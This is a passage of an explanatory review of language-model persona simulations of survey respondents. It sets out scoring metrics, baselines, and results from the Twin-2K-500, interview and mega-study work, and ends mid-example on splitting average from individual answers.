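Adding attributes splits the groups further, which can reduce the average variance within them and can never increase it. That variance would be zero if each person had their own group. However, each added attribute also multiplies the number of combinations, leaving fewer people in each group.

Chapman, Love and colleagues (2008), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Personas as Information*, measured how fast this happens. They were studying the invented customers that product designers use, long before language models, but those descriptions are also lists of attributes. If the attributes are independent and each value is equally common, the share of people who match a description is

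1/n₁ × 1/n₂ × … × 1/n_K,

where each n is the number of possible values of one attribute and K is the number of attributes. With five attributes that have two to four values each, a description fits about 0.5 percent of people.

Real attributes often go together, so the researchers also counted matches in six market research surveys of 268 to 10,307 respondents. For each survey they generated 10,000 random descriptions with 2 to 11 attributes, choosing common values more often than rare ones. With nine or more attributes, even the description at the 99th percentile for matches fit nobody in five of the six surveys. A carefully designed description might fit more people than a random one, a question Chapman and colleagues left open.

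Nine attributes with three values each make 19,683 archetypes, so each would represent about 427 of the 8.4 million simulated New Yorkers. At three queries per archetype, one weekly decision would take 59,049 queries instead of the roughly 400 that the New York study used. Cheaper models could make this affordable, but checking the answers would still require data from enough real people. Twin-2K-500, the public data set, has 2,058 participants, or about one for every ten archetypes.

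More attributes also help only if they are the right ones, as the toothpaste example showed. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* points out that researchers often do not know which characteristics should define a subgroup of patients. On average, people with mood disorders have higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol. But when researchers followed 30 individuals over time, the link between mood and cortisol differed greatly from person to person. A prompt can't include the characteristics that explain these differences if nobody knows what they are.

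### How much a simulation can claim

Wu and colleagues propose limiting what researchers claim from a simulation according to how well its mean and variance match those of real people. If the mean is right but the variance is too low, they accept conclusions about the broad pattern of a group's behaviour, advise caution about exact proportions, and reject conclusions about what particular simulated people did. If the mean is also wrong, researchers may learn little about real people from the simulation.

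In one example, players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 often chose 33, 50 and 66, as people did, but chose the numbers in between much less often than people did. A researcher could use GPT-4's choices to identify the popular guesses but not to estimate how many people make each one.

The paper also reviews 21 simulation studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared their results with human data or earlier findings about people, and all 14 checked the mean. Nine also checked the variance, and seven of those found less than among humans. Nine of the 21 studies asked questions that depend heavily on differences between people, such as how opinions polarise, but only four of those checked both the mean and the variance.

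Researchers can decide how much variety they need by asking whether they could still answer their research question if every simulated person behaved like the average. If not, current language model simulations may be unsuitable, according to Wu and colleagues.

The best reply is that models with nearly identical people have taught social scientists a lot. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, people with the same mild preferences about their neighbours end up living in separate areas. A simulation with language models reproduced the result even though its people were fairly alike. Wu and colleagues accept this example and agree that identical people are enough for some questions, such as whether a market can settle at a stable price.

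Researchers may not know beforehand whether grouping people will change the total. Replacing everyone in Granovetter's crowd with the average person gives a clear answer, that nobody riots, with no sign that it is wrong. Researchers can test for this by running the simulation again with lasting differences between people added and seeing whether the total changes. Checking the mean and variance each week is not enough, because the archetype in the isolation example passes both checks every week. Wu and colleagues list consistency over time as a separate requirement.

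Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, object for a different reason. They argue that models are useful because they simplify, and that language models add detail that hides the cause of a result. Their example is the Bass model from 1969, which predicts how a new product spreads:

new adopters = (a + b × F) × (1 − F)

F is the share of people who already have the product, a is the effect of advertising and b is the effect of imitation. If sales rise too slowly, a researcher can change a or b and know what the change means.

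In a thought experiment, they rebuild this model with 100 simulated people who talk to one another, including Novy, who loves new technology, and Stony, who distrusts it. Each step creates a problem:

- One step of the model stands for a year, but a conversation lasts minutes.
- The researchers have to cut off small talk, which makes the conversations less natural.
- If the prompt tells people to count how many friends have bought the product, the conversations become unnecessary.
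- Stony has to stay cautious but also change his mind believably over the years.
- At the end there are thousands of pages of dialogue and no clear way to tell why the sales curve has its shape.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the result is too detailed to explain anything and too artificial to be realistic. They prefer using language models where the conversation itself matters, such as mock trials or training for doctors.

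Archetypes avoid much of this, because the simulated people never talk and the language model supplies only probabilities. Researchers can compare these probabilities with a survey and change one to see what happens. Zeng and colleagues would call this a return to simple rules, and it largely is. The language model then suggests the rules, which is useful when no survey has measured them.

But with weekly redraws, Stony may still refuse a product one week and buy it the next for no reason. Giving him a fixed tendency keeps him cautious, but the researchers must then use data that follow real people over time to decide how fast that tendency changes.

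## How a simulation is scored against real people

Checks of mean and variance have blind spots, and so do other common scores. A simulation can get nearly full marks on one score and zero on another. A small example shows what each score responds to. Four people answer three questions on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Person | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70 | 30 | 50 |
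| Ben | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Chris | 80 | 10 | 60 |
| Ellen | 90 | 20 | 50 |
| Item mean | 80 | 20 | 50 |

Three simulations predict these answers. The flat simulation predicts the item mean for everyone, as in the toothpaste example. The swapped simulation gives each person someone else's answers, like the shuffled simulation in that example. Anna gets Ellen's answers, Ben gets Anna's, Chris gets Ben's and Ellen gets Chris's. The shifted simulation adds 10 points to each person's own answers.

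| Score | Flat | Swapped | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy divided by a retest accuracy of 96% | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Exact matches | 50% | 17% | 0% |
| Correlation across questions, average of four people | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Correlation across people, average of three questions | none | −0.33 | 1 |
| Spread ratio | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total variation distance | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
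| Wasserstein distance, in points | 5 | 0 | 10 |

### Accuracy

The usual formula is

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute error / range of the scale).

The absolute error is the distance between a simulated answer and the real one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the simulation answers 6, the error is one point out of a possible six, and the accuracy is 83 percent. The flat simulation is 10 points off on six of the twelve answers and right on the other six. Its average error is 5 points out of a possible 100, so its accuracy is 95 percent.

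This score favors guesses near the middle of the scale. If real answers were spread evenly over a scale, always guessing the midpoint would be off by a quarter of the scale on average and score 75 percent, while guessing at random would score 67 percent. In the study by Peng and colleagues, random answers scored 62.9 percent and twins built from 500 answers scored 74.8 percent. The useful range of scores is therefore much narrower than 0 to 100 percent.

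The swapped and shifted simulations also have the same accuracy, 90 percent, although the swapped one assigns every person's answers to somebody else and the shifted one puts all four people in the right order on every question.

When the answers are categories, such as "favor" and "oppose", researchers count exact matches instead. This is harsh on a long scale. If the person said 80, an answer of 70 counts as just as wrong as an answer of 0, so the shifted simulation gets no credit.

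### Dividing by people's own consistency

People do not always repeat their own answers, so some studies ask the same questions twice and divide:

relative accuracy = simulation's accuracy / accuracy of people's own repeated answers.

Suppose the four people's second answers differ from their first by 4 points on average. Their retest accuracy is then 96 percent, and the flat simulation's 95 percent accuracy is 99 percent of that. If their second answers differed by 8 points, the flat simulation would score 103 percent, because the average it gives for everyone would be closer to their first answers than their own second answers were.

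Dividing by retest accuracy allows for people's inconsistency, but a persona still gets full credit for guessing what most people say. Park and colleagues tested their personas on the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, and participants matched their own answers 79.5 percent of the time after two weeks. Predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone was right 59.3 percent of the time, which is 75 percent of the retest figure, and random guessing reached 44 percent of it. When Ahn and colleagues rebuilt the accuracy test that Toubia and colleagues had used for their twins, the twins reached 89.0 percent of retest accuracy, while predicting the mean answer to each item reached 92.6 percent.

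A stricter calculation starts counting from the most common answer:

(simulation − most common answer) / (retest − most common answer).

The demographic personas of Park and colleagues matched 60.4 percent of GSS answers, and their richest personas, which combined interviews and surveys, matched 72.8 percent. These scores are 76 and 92 percent of retest accuracy. The stricter formula gives 5 and 67 percent, a much wider gap.

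### Two correlations with the same name

A correlation measures whether two lists of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 to 1 (exactly in step):

r = Σ (x − mean of x)(y − mean of y) / √( Σ (x − mean of x)² × Σ (y − mean of y)² ).

Researchers apply correlation in two directions. One is across questions for a single person. For Chris, x is his three answers, 80, 10 and 60, and y is the simulation's three answers for him. The flat simulation correlates 0.97 with Chris and between 0.98 and 1 with the others. These correlations are high because all four people rate question 1 high and question 2 low, which anyone who knows the questions could guess.

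The same effect appears in real data. Ahn and colleagues computed this correlation for 1,567 participants in the study by Peng and colleagues. On average, a twin's answers correlated 0.35 with those of the person it simulated, while the average answers of all the other participants correlated 0.415 with that person's answers.

We can also compute the correlation across people for a single question. For question 1, x is the four people's answers and y is the four simulated answers. The item mean doesn't help here because it is the same for everyone. For the flat simulation, the formula divides zero by zero, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as a correlation of 0. The swapped simulation scores −0.5, 0 and −0.5 on the three questions.

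Correlation across people is more relevant for telling individuals apart, but it ignores the level of the answers. A simulation whose answers are all too high by the same amount scores a perfect 1 and would still overstate sales. On one question about feeling a lack of control, replacing demographic personas with full ones raised the correlation across people from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 89.2 to 90.7 percent.

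A positive correlation across people can also arise when the simulation has no information about them. Peng and colleagues gave some participants different versions of the same question. Their empty persona's answers varied with the version and had an average correlation of 0.08.

### Spread and distance between distributions

The remaining scores don't depend on who gave which answer. The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the human answers. The flat simulation scores 0, which reveals its lack of variation, but the swapped simulation still scores a perfect 1.

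Total variation distance compares the share of people who choose each option. If P(k) is the real share for option k and Q(k) is the simulated share, then

total variation = ½ × Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|.

On question 1, 25 percent of the real people answered 70, 50 percent answered 80 and 25 percent answered 90. The flat simulation answers 80 for everyone, so the shares differ by 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and half the sum of these differences is 0.5. Half the simulated answers would therefore have to change to match the real shares.

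The formula ignores the order of the options, so it doesn't show that the shifted simulation is further off than the flat one. Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, accounts for order. It is the average distance the simulated answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. With equal numbers of real and simulated people, it can be calculated by sorting both lists of answers and averaging the gaps between answers at the same position, which gives 5 points for the flat simulation and 10 for the shifted one. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a set of eleven tests from a company that sells simulations, uses total variation for categories and Wasserstein distance for numbers.

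A third measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares both distributions with M, the average of the two:

JS = ½ Σ P(k) log( P(k) / M(k) ) + ½ Σ Q(k) log( Q(k) / M(k) ).

It is 0 for identical distributions. Some researchers report its square root, which is larger for values between 0 and 1, so figures from different papers are often not comparable.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, turned total variation into a score out of 100 by comparing it with U, an even split among all the options:

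S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U)).

A simulation that does only as well as an even split scores 0. In practice, the divisor is the average TV(P, U) of the whole data set, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero when real answers are evenly split. The best of the 45 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten scored below 0. If the four people in the example had eleven options, from 0 to 100 in tens, the flat simulation would score 31 and the swapped one 100.

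The swapped simulation gets a perfect score on all of these distances. Chidichimo and colleagues therefore add tests that compare each person's real answers with their simulated ones, and advise researchers to choose the tests that fit the intended use instead of applying a single pass mark.

### What to compare a score with

A score means little without knowing what a cruder method gets on the same people and questions. These are the baselines a fair test needs, with the human data each one requires:

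| Baseline | Prediction | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | Any option, by chance | None |
| Empty persona | The language model's answer with no description of a person | None |
| Demographics only | The language model's answer given age, sex, education and so on | The person's demographics |
| Item mean or most common answer | The same for everyone | Other people's answers to the same question |
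| Simple statistical model | A formula or set of decision rules that links background to answers | Other people's answers and background, and the person's background |

In the study by Peng and colleagues, accuracy was 62.9 percent for random answers, 73.4 percent for an empty persona, 74.6 percent for demographics only and 74.8 percent for the full persona. The empty persona gave the model no information about the person, yet it achieved 10.5 of the 11.9 points that the full persona gained over chance. The difference between demographics only and the full persona was not statistically significant. The correlation across people rose more steadily, from 0.001 for random answers to 0.08 for the empty persona, 0.145 for demographics only and 0.197 for the full persona.

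Ahn and colleagues added the item mean as a baseline. They predicted each person's answer to an item by averaging only the other participants' answers to it. This baseline beat the language model in all four data sets they examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points of accuracy.

### The dispute over baselines that have seen human answers

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) simulated members of a Dutch survey panel. They deliberately left out the baselines in the last two rows of the table, which they call oracle references. They argued that a simulation is meant to predict answers that nobody has collected yet, whereas a researcher can only know the most common answer after running the survey. As a baseline, they instead used the model without any personal information and asked it each question 500 times.

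The objection is sound if the decision is whether to use a simulation for a new question, because a company with an untested product has no item mean to fall back on. It does not apply to interpreting a score. If a study reports 75 percent accuracy as evidence that its twins resemble particular people, and a flat prediction scores 77 percent, the 75 percent cannot support that claim, even if the flat prediction would not have been available in advance. Ahn and colleagues use the flat prediction in this way.

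The case against using a statistical model as a comparison is stronger, because the model learns how background relates to answers to the same question it is predicting. Ahn and colleagues fitted one to the records behind the personas, and it explained 15.35 percent of the variation in people's deviations on the Twin-2K-500 questions, compared with 5.28 percent for the language model. They report this result only as a reference for how much information the records contain. Park and colleagues likewise describe their trained models as a benchmark for one specific task.

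Some baselines fall between the two positions. Park and colleagues predicted their participants' answers using the most common answers from the 2022 GSS, which surveyed different people. These predictions matched 56.3 percent of the participants' answers on the 132 questions included in both surveys. Anyone could have made them beforehand, but only for questions that an earlier survey had included.

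Peng and colleagues worked out how many real respondents it takes to match the twins. They trained decision trees on the same personal records plus real answers from a growing number of participants. The twins ranked people about as well as trees trained on roughly 180 participants, but were only as accurate as trees trained on about 75. By the researchers' rough calculation, the twins estimated the average answer to a question about as well as a survey of ten people would. On these measures, the twins would be of some use to a company that cannot reach any customers, but of little use to one that can easily reach a few hundred.

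### A test against a lookup table

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, ran the most direct test of demographic personas against simple baselines. They used 10 questions from the 2016 to 2024 waves of the GSS and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as religion, corruption and immigration. The GSS pool had 14,704 respondents and the World Values Survey pool had 91,774 in 63 countries.

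The study drew about 100 respondents per question from the General Social Survey (GSS) and the World Values Survey. The GSS prompts listed age, sex, race, degree, region, political views and party. The World Values Survey prompts listed age group, sex, education, type of settlement and country. One prompt format asked the model for a single answer, and the other asked for the probability of each option, with the most probable option counted as the model's answer. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, all of which have successors.

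The main baseline was a demographic lookup table. Chen and colleagues built it from half of the respondents and tested it on people from the other half. For an American, the table gives the most common answer among people with the same degree, race, sex and political views. If there are fewer than 20 such people, it uses degree and race alone, and if there are still too few, it gives the most common answer overall. For the World Values Survey, it starts with country, education and age group.

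The lookup table matched 58.9 percent of GSS answers and 38.8 percent of World Values Survey answers. The next table shows how many percentage points each model was behind it on the same people:

| Model | GSS, one answer | GSS, probabilities | World Values, one answer | World Values, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −21.8 | −13.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −2.6 | −0.1 | −15.2 | −11.1 |
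| Llama 3.1 8B | −9.3 | −7.7 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.1 | −0.8 | −13.9 | −12.1 |

No model beat the table on either survey. On the GSS, the three stronger models came close enough that most of the differences could be due to chance. Reversing the order of the answer options raised Haiku's accuracy from 58.7 to 60.6 percent, a gain larger than its 0.3-point deficit. A logistic regression given the same demographics scored 62.2 percent, so the prompts contained a little more information than the models used.

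Two of the probability results are unreliable because 85 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's replies and 40 percent of Haiku's on the World Values Survey were invalid. The table above excludes these replies. In this format, 57 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's GSS replies were also invalid.

The large deficits on the World Values Survey are partly due to scoring by exact match. Most of the survey's questions have ten-point scales, where exact matches are rare and always choosing the most common answer is the best way to get them. Sonnet's accuracy was 15 points lower than the lookup table's, but its average error was about 6 percent higher, at 1.84 scale points compared with 1.74.

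Chen and colleagues also scored the full set of probabilities, using two formulas that reward a model for putting high probability on the real answer:

- log-loss = −log(p), where p is the probability given to the real answer
- Brier score = Σ (p(k) − y(k))², where y(k) is 1 for the option the person chose and 0 for the others

Lower log-loss is better. Sonnet did slightly worse than the lookup table on both surveys, with a log-loss of 0.84 against 0.81 on the GSS and 1.88 against 1.85 on the World Values Survey.

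The same models scored well when Chen and colleagues compared only the overall distribution of answers. With the probability format, Sonnet's Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real distribution was 0.017 on the GSS and 0.037 on the World Values Survey. This measure alone does not show that a lookup table predicts individuals in the World Values Survey better.

The lookup table had a large advantage because it used the answers of roughly 7,000 Americans and 46,000 people worldwide. The language models received no survey answers in their prompts, although both surveys are public and may have been in their training text. A near tie on the GSS is therefore useful to a team that has no survey of its own. The World Values Survey result is more discouraging, because simulated respondents would be most useful in countries where surveys are scarce.

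The test covers only demographic personas, which are close to archetypes. A newer model does not seem to change the result for them. When Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, their demographic personas did only 1.1 points better than always predicting the most common GSS answer. Their richest personas did 13.5 points better than that baseline and matched decision trees trained on other participants' answers, with the personas scoring 72.8 percent and the trees 72.6 percent.

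## Tests that pair each person with a simulated copy

Three linked studies collected a long record about each participant, built a simulated copy from it and compared the two answer by answer. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans in 2024. Toubia and colleagues created the public data set Twin-2K-500 in early 2025. Peng and colleagues then invited the people in that data set back for 19 new studies, which they call a mega-study. Park's study and Twin-2K-500 seemed to succeed and the mega-study seemed to fail, although the simulated copies in Twin-2K-500 and the mega-study did about equally well on the only score reported for both.

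### The interview study

Park and colleagues first released their work in November 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. A survey firm recruited the participants to match the US adult population on age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each participant earned $60 for the interview and a first round of tests, and $30 for repeating the tests two weeks later. Of the 1,458 people who finished the first round, 1,052 finished the second.

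A voice program ran the interviews, reading from a script written for the American Voices Project, a research project on Americans' lives. The script begins by asking people to tell their life story. After each reply, GPT-4o decided whether to move on or ask a follow-up question. If someone mentioned loving nature as a child in New Hampshire, the program might ask which trails they remembered. It asked an average of 82 follow-up questions per interview. The researchers used a script written by others so that they could not slant it towards their own tests.

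The original simulation predicted an answer in three steps:

1. GPT-4o wrote up to 20 notes on the participant from the viewpoint of each of four experts: a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer.
2. For each question, it picked the expert whose field fitted best and added that expert's notes to the transcript.
3. It described the kind of person who would choose each option, considered why this participant might choose it, and then predicted an answer.

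These simulations matched participants' GSS answers 85 percent as well as participants matched their own answers two weeks later. In 2026, the researchers revised the paper under a new title and rebuilt the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, without the expert notes. Simulations built from interviews alone then matched 69.4 percent of answers, or 87 percent of the rate at which participants matched their own.

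Results on the other tests were mixed. On a personality questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5, personas that combined interviews and surveys were off by 0.47 points on average. Demographic personas were off by 0.65, the same as predicting the average person for everyone. People's own second answers differed from their first by 0.30.

Participants also played five games for real money, including one in which they decided how much of a sum to share with a stranger. None of the prompted personas predicted these choices reliably better than guessing the average choice for everyone. In five published experiments, the combined personas overstated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. They did distinguish large effects from small ones, with a correlation of 0.92, though this is based on only five experiments.

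Academic researchers can apply for access to the survey answers of the participants and every simulation, which lets them check the scores. The interviews remain private, so outsiders cannot rebuild the personas based on them.

### Twin-2K-500

Toubia and colleagues wanted a data set that anyone could use. They withheld the answers to the 88 repeated questions, which covered 16 classic experiments and 40 product purchases, from each persona and had the twin predict them. The twins, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, reached an accuracy of 71.7 percent, compared with 59.2 percent for random guessing. People who answered the questions again reached 81.7 percent, so the twins were 88 percent as accurate as the people themselves.

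The researchers tried twelve versions with different models, formats, summaries and instructions, including one with fine-tuning. All twelve scored between 67.9 and 71.9 percent.

The classic experiments also test whether the twins make the same mistakes as people, which accuracy does not measure. In experiments that gave different participants different versions of a question, the twins reproduced six of the ten effects that the human participants showed. In experiments that gave everyone the same questions, they reproduced two of five effects.

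One question was whether to take a vaccine that carries a 5 percent risk of death to protect against a flu that kills 10 percent of those who catch it. About 45 percent of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4 percent of their simulated twins. Another question was which of two lotteries to choose, one safer and one with a larger prize. People split between them, but every twin chose the safer one. A third tested whether an irrelevant number influences estimates of how many African countries are in the United Nations. The number had no effect on the twins, because 98.8 percent of them gave the correct answer, 54.

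### The mega-study

Twenty-three researchers, most of them at Columbia University, designed the mega-study, and each was interested in twins in their own field. They preregistered 164 outcomes, publishing in advance what they would measure. The topics included hiring algorithms, online privacy, luxury goods and the sharing of misinformation. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 people from the Twin-2K-500 panel took part, many in several studies.

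For each participant, software turned the completed survey into text, deleted the answers and gave the rest to that person's twin, which ran on GPT-4.1. If a study had randomly assigned someone to one version of a question, the twin got the same version.

The full persona's average accuracy was 74.8 percent, hardly better than the 74.6 percent for demographics only. Its correlation across people was higher, at 0.197 compared with 0.145, and was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues compare the full persona's average correlation to the correlation between height and intelligence.

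The twins' averages differed from the human averages by a mean of 0.352 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 outcomes. The researchers based their comparison with a survey of ten people on this figure. Squaring 0.352 gives about 0.12, and the squared error of an average from n people is 1/n on the same scale, so n is about ten, or eight without rounding. This estimate slightly favors the twins because 0.352 is an average of absolute errors rather than the root of an average of squares. A survey's average absolute error is about 0.8/√n, which equals 0.352 when n is about five.

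The twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. Correlations between the twins' and people's answers were higher than average for questions about cognitive skills, personality and interactions with technology. They were lower for questions about politics and questions where one answer would make the respondent look good.

The researchers also asked 68 people, mainly academics and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments for both the humans and the twins. The actual effect on humans fell within the predictions' margin of error in all five experiments, but the effect on the twins fell outside it in three. Experts who know how people tend to behave may therefore fail to notice where a simulation goes wrong.

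### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues looked for patterns in the errors and found five. They had preregistered the outcomes and basic scores but not these patterns, so the patterns are findings for others to test.

The twins had *insufficient individuation*, meaning that they stayed too close to the model's default answers. On average, their answers differed from the empty persona's by 0.175 of the scale and from their own humans' by 0.252. Even a very good copy would differ somewhat from its human, because people are inconsistent. In Twin-2K-500, people's second answers differed from their first by about 0.18 of the scale. The small spread of the twins' answers is clearer evidence of insufficient individuation.

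The full twins were even closer to the demographics-only personas, at 0.132, which the researchers call *stereotyping*. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news release about the study, describes stereotyping as answering like an average woman rather than an individual woman. Some similarity is expected because the two personas share a model and 14 facts. But if the other 486 or so answers had mattered much, the twins would have been further from the demographics-only personas and closer to the people they simulate.

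Accuracy also depended on the person being simulated. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict each twin's accuracy from the person's demographics. Twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. The researchers call this *representation bias*. A company that used twins to decide which customers to listen to would have less accurate information about its poorer customers.

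The twins showed *ideological bias* by favouring both people and technology more than the humans did. They were more likely to say that people are fair and can be trusted, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring. They also gave ideas lower creativity ratings for coming from humans.

The last distortion, *hyper-rationality*, is a tendency to know too much and reason too well. In one experiment, the twins did not show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more popular. They also tended to answer factual questions perfectly, where people made mistakes.

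### Other models and settings

The researchers repeated the tests with GPT-5, DeepSeek, several Gemini models including Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500. They also tested Centaur, an existing Llama model trained to predict human behaviour, which did worse than GPT-4.1.

The researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks among likely continuations. The best result came from GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0, where the model nearly always gives its most probable reply. Its correlation was 0.232 and its accuracy 75.2 percent, compared with 0.197 and 74.8 percent at the original setting of 0.7. Random picks add differences between twins that are unrelated to the people they simulate, so removing this randomness can raise the correlation.

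All of these models have successors. In the interview study, replacing GPT-4o with the newer Claude Opus 5.5 raised GSS accuracy by an average of 4.1 points across the five kinds of persona. But the richest persona gained only 0.2 points more than the demographic one, a difference that could be due to chance. The newer model was better at predicting Americans' answers in general, but detailed information about each person helped it about as much as it had helped GPT-4o.

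### Why the results look so different

Stanford HAI announced the interview study in *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*. Gupta (2026) covered the mega-study for Science News in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*.

Most of the contrast between Twin-2K-500 and the mega-study comes from the choice of score. The twins' accuracy was 71.7 percent in Twin-2K-500 and 74.8 percent in the mega-study, or 12.5 and 11.9 points better than random answers. Peng and colleagues did not divide the mega-study's accuracy by people's retest accuracy. If retest accuracy had been 81.7 percent, as in Twin-2K-500, they could have reported a relative accuracy of 92 percent, higher than in either of the earlier studies. They instead compared the twins with personas that had little or no personal information and calculated the correlation across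 people, and both methods made similar accuracy look poor.

The interview study's simulations predicted individuals better than the mega-study's did. On GSS questions with ordered answers, the richest personas of Park and colleagues had a correlation of 0.64 with people's answers, using a formula that allows for coarse answer scales. When people answered the same questions twice, their two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.76. The formula alone can't explain the gap between 0.64 and the mega-study's 0.197.

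Differences between the questions probably explain much of it. The GSS includes many questions about a person's background, which come up naturally when people tell their life story. The original GPT-4o results for single questions show how much this matters:

| GSS question | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status | 97% | 0.96 |
| Vote for president in 2016 | 77% | 0.72 |
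| Confidence in Congress | 55% | 0.22 |
| Spending on space exploration | 33% | 0.17 |
| Whether police may hit someone who insults them | 94% | −0.01 |

The simulation in the last row is nearly always right but does not predict who disagrees, because almost everybody gives the same answer. The correlations for confidence in Congress and spending on space are close to the mega-study's average.

The mega-study's questions were often about subjects that the personas did not cover. Even the decision trees that Peng and colleagues trained on the same records and 650 participants' real answers had a correlation below 0.29. The twins' 0.197 looks less disappointing by comparison, since they had no such answers to learn from. Either the records lack most of what determines these answers, or people's answers to new questions are hard to predict from any record.

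A smaller test supports the idea that people's answers in new situations are harder to predict. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere interviewed 54 people about topics such as public surveillance and housing, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026). The best model inferred people's current beliefs with 77.6 percent accuracy but predicted their answers in new hypothetical situations with only 68.6 percent accuracy. When people answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 85.7 percent of the time. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49 percent of the time about whether a view would change. When it judged that a view would change, it was right about the direction 89 percent of the time.

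### Two kinds of leakage

A simulation can also seem more accurate than it is if its input reveals the answers. Peng and colleagues raised this concern about both earlier studies, but the two cases differ.

In the interview study, a transcript might already contain the answer to a survey question. Park and colleagues compared all 54,694 pairs of interview and GSS questions and removed 27 GSS questions that were too similar to something in the interview. Even so, participants stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions in their interviews, and about four in ten more could be inferred from what they said. A participant who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. The test is still fair, because a twin is meant to make such inferences, but the score is little evidence of how accurately a twin answers questions when the interview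 contains no relevant information.

The language model's training data might have included the experiments in Twin-2K-500, since most of the studies are famous and their results appear in textbooks. The mega-study tested for this with the default effect, people's tendency to stay with the preselected option. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment but none in a new version.

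This kind of leakage helps a simulation reproduce an average effect, but it cannot help it predict which participants will show that effect. The twins also failed to reproduce several famous findings in Twin-2K-500, such as the one about the United Nations. Leakage is therefore a good reason to distrust successful replications of well-known experiments, but it does not explain the interview study's accuracy on individuals.

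### The reply from the interview study

The defenders' best argument is that the five distortions come from thin personas and older models. In their 2026 revision, Park and colleagues tested for these distortions in their own data. With Claude Opus 5.5, their demographic personas had most of them, and personas that combined interviews and surveys had much less of several:

| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and surveys | People themselves |
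|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a simulation that has no personal information | 75% | 64% | |
| Agreement with the person's own answers | 61% | 73% | 80% |
| Spread ratio | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Accuracy gap between education groups, in points | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

The first two rows, from 200 participants, reverse the mega-study's result on individuation. The combined personas were closer to the people they simulated than to the model's default. They also agreed with the person 3.6 points more often than with a prediction from age, gender, race, ideology and party. Neither kind of persona leaned strongly left or right, though this check did not cover attitudes to technology. The games for real money showed no improvement in hyper-rationality.

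This is good evidence that stereotyping and insufficient individuation are not inevitable. It is weaker evidence that richer personas restore variety, because the improvement depends on the model. With GPT-4o, the demographic personas already had a spread ratio of 0.94, and adding interviews and surveys lowered it to 0.91. With Claude Opus 5.5, the demographic personas varied much less, so the interviews had more missing variety to restore.

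Park and colleagues found that the 2022 GSS described their participants as a group better than their interview-based personas did, but the personas predicted individual answers better. The total variation distance from the participants' distribution of answers was 0.071 for the GSS and 0.106 for the richest personas. On the same questions, the personas matched 71.8 percent of individual answers, while the most common GSS answers matched 56.3 percent.

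Three of the researchers founded Simile, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study, collected the data and did the first analysis before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards. Their original preregistration did not include the distortion tests.

Park and colleagues also acknowledge a limit that fits the mega-study's results. They write that interviews and surveys are worth collecting when they cover the subject of later questions. An interview about fashion would not be worth collecting for a simulation about exercise.

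## Separating the average answer from the individual answer

A simulation can score well by predicting how people usually answer a question, how a particular person's answer differs from the usual one, or both. Ahn and colleagues separated these two sources of accuracy and estimated how much of the difference between people could be predicted at all. They concluded that the simulations they studied mostly give the average answer, a pattern they call *item-mean surrogacy*.

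Ahn and colleagues mainly scored simulations that other researchers had built. Three of these were described earlier: the mega-study's twins, the original twins from Twin-2K-500, and GPT-3's answers to the ANES. The fourth comes from Socrates, an open model fine-tuned on SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science studies. Ahn and colleagues kept only questions with an ordered answer scale and converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 100.

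### Three splits

Suppose four people rate their support for a sugar tax and for Sunday shopping from 0 to 100, then rate both again four weeks later. The number in brackets is the rating's deviation from the item mean.

| Person | Sugar tax, first | Sugar tax, second | Sunday shopping, first | Sunday shopping, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 85 (+25) | 85 (+25) | 25 (−15) | 25 (−15) |
| Ben | 45 (−15) | 65 (+5) | 65 (+25) | 45 (+5) |
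| Chris | 55 (−5) | 55 (−5) | 35 (−5) | 35 (−5) |
| Ellen | 55 (−5) | 35 (−25) | 35 (−5) | 55 (+15) |
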